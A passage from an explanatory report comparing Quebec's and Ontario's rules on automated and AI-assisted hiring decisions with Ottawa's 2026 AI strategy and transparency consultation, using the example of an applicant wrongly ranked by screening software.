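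### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec already has the right that the federal bill would have created. Since September 2023, its private-sector privacy law has covered decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. A company must tell the person that the decision was automated no later than when it gives them the decision. If they ask, it must tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and that they have the right to correct the information. It must also let them make their case to an employee who can review the decision.

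Of the laws in the table, this one is the best for the stock manager. The main factors would include her two years of experience, so she would see the mistake and could tell someone with the power to act. Quebec's privacy regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and courts can impose higher ones. Public bodies in the province have similar duties, which cover some of the provincial decisions that the federal directive doesn't.

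The weak point of Quebec's law is that it covers only decisions made exclusively by automated processing. If the recruiter had clicked through all 400 names in ten minutes, the company could argue that a human took part. Colorado's law covers that case because it tests for material influence. A law with Colorado's scope and Quebec's explanation requirement would be better than either.

Ontario requires far less. Since January 2026, employers with 25 or more staff have had to say in public job advertisements if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They don't have to say what the AI does or offer any way to challenge it. The same rules entitle interviewed applicants to hear within 45 days whether the employer has made a decision, but this doesn't cover people the software rejected before the interviews. Those people can at least learn from the advertisement that the employer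 uses AI, which many applicants in New York City don't find out.

### Ottawa's 2026 plans

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and create 250,000 jobs in five years (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). The government argues that people won't use AI they don't trust, so it promised stronger protection for personal information, rules on online safety, and more transparency about AI. This would be the government's third attempt at privacy reform, after bills that lapsed in 2021 and 2025.

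In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), the National Union of Public and General Employees complained that the strategy gives no dates for any of this legislation and doesn't describe what it would contain. The union also said that workers get a say over new technology mainly through bargaining, and that the strategy doesn't mention strengthening labour law. The Conservatives and independent experts called the document "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). That criticism seems fair, because the strategy sets a precise target for adoption and none for protection.

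Some detail came in July, when Solomon opened a consultation on AI transparency that ran until 23 September. He argued that "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust". Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026) lists its five topics:

- identifying AI-generated content
- telling people when they are dealing with an AI system
- publishing information about how systems work and how developers built them
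- reporting serious incidents
- keeping track of AI agents

The magazine told employers to expect federal duties like Ontario's, covering hiring and performance management, and said they might have to explain what a tool does, what data it uses and how humans oversee it. The discussion paper holds companies responsible whether they use AI or develop it, but none of its five topics is about decisions. Rules on chatbots and deepfakes wouldn't help someone whom software has ranked 180th, and a public description of the ranking model wouldn't include her dates.

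Parliament may not be able to help her much, because the provinces regulate most private employment in Canada. A federal act could impose duties on the company that sells the software, as the lapsed bill would have done, but any right to an explanation from the shop would probably still have to come from her province.
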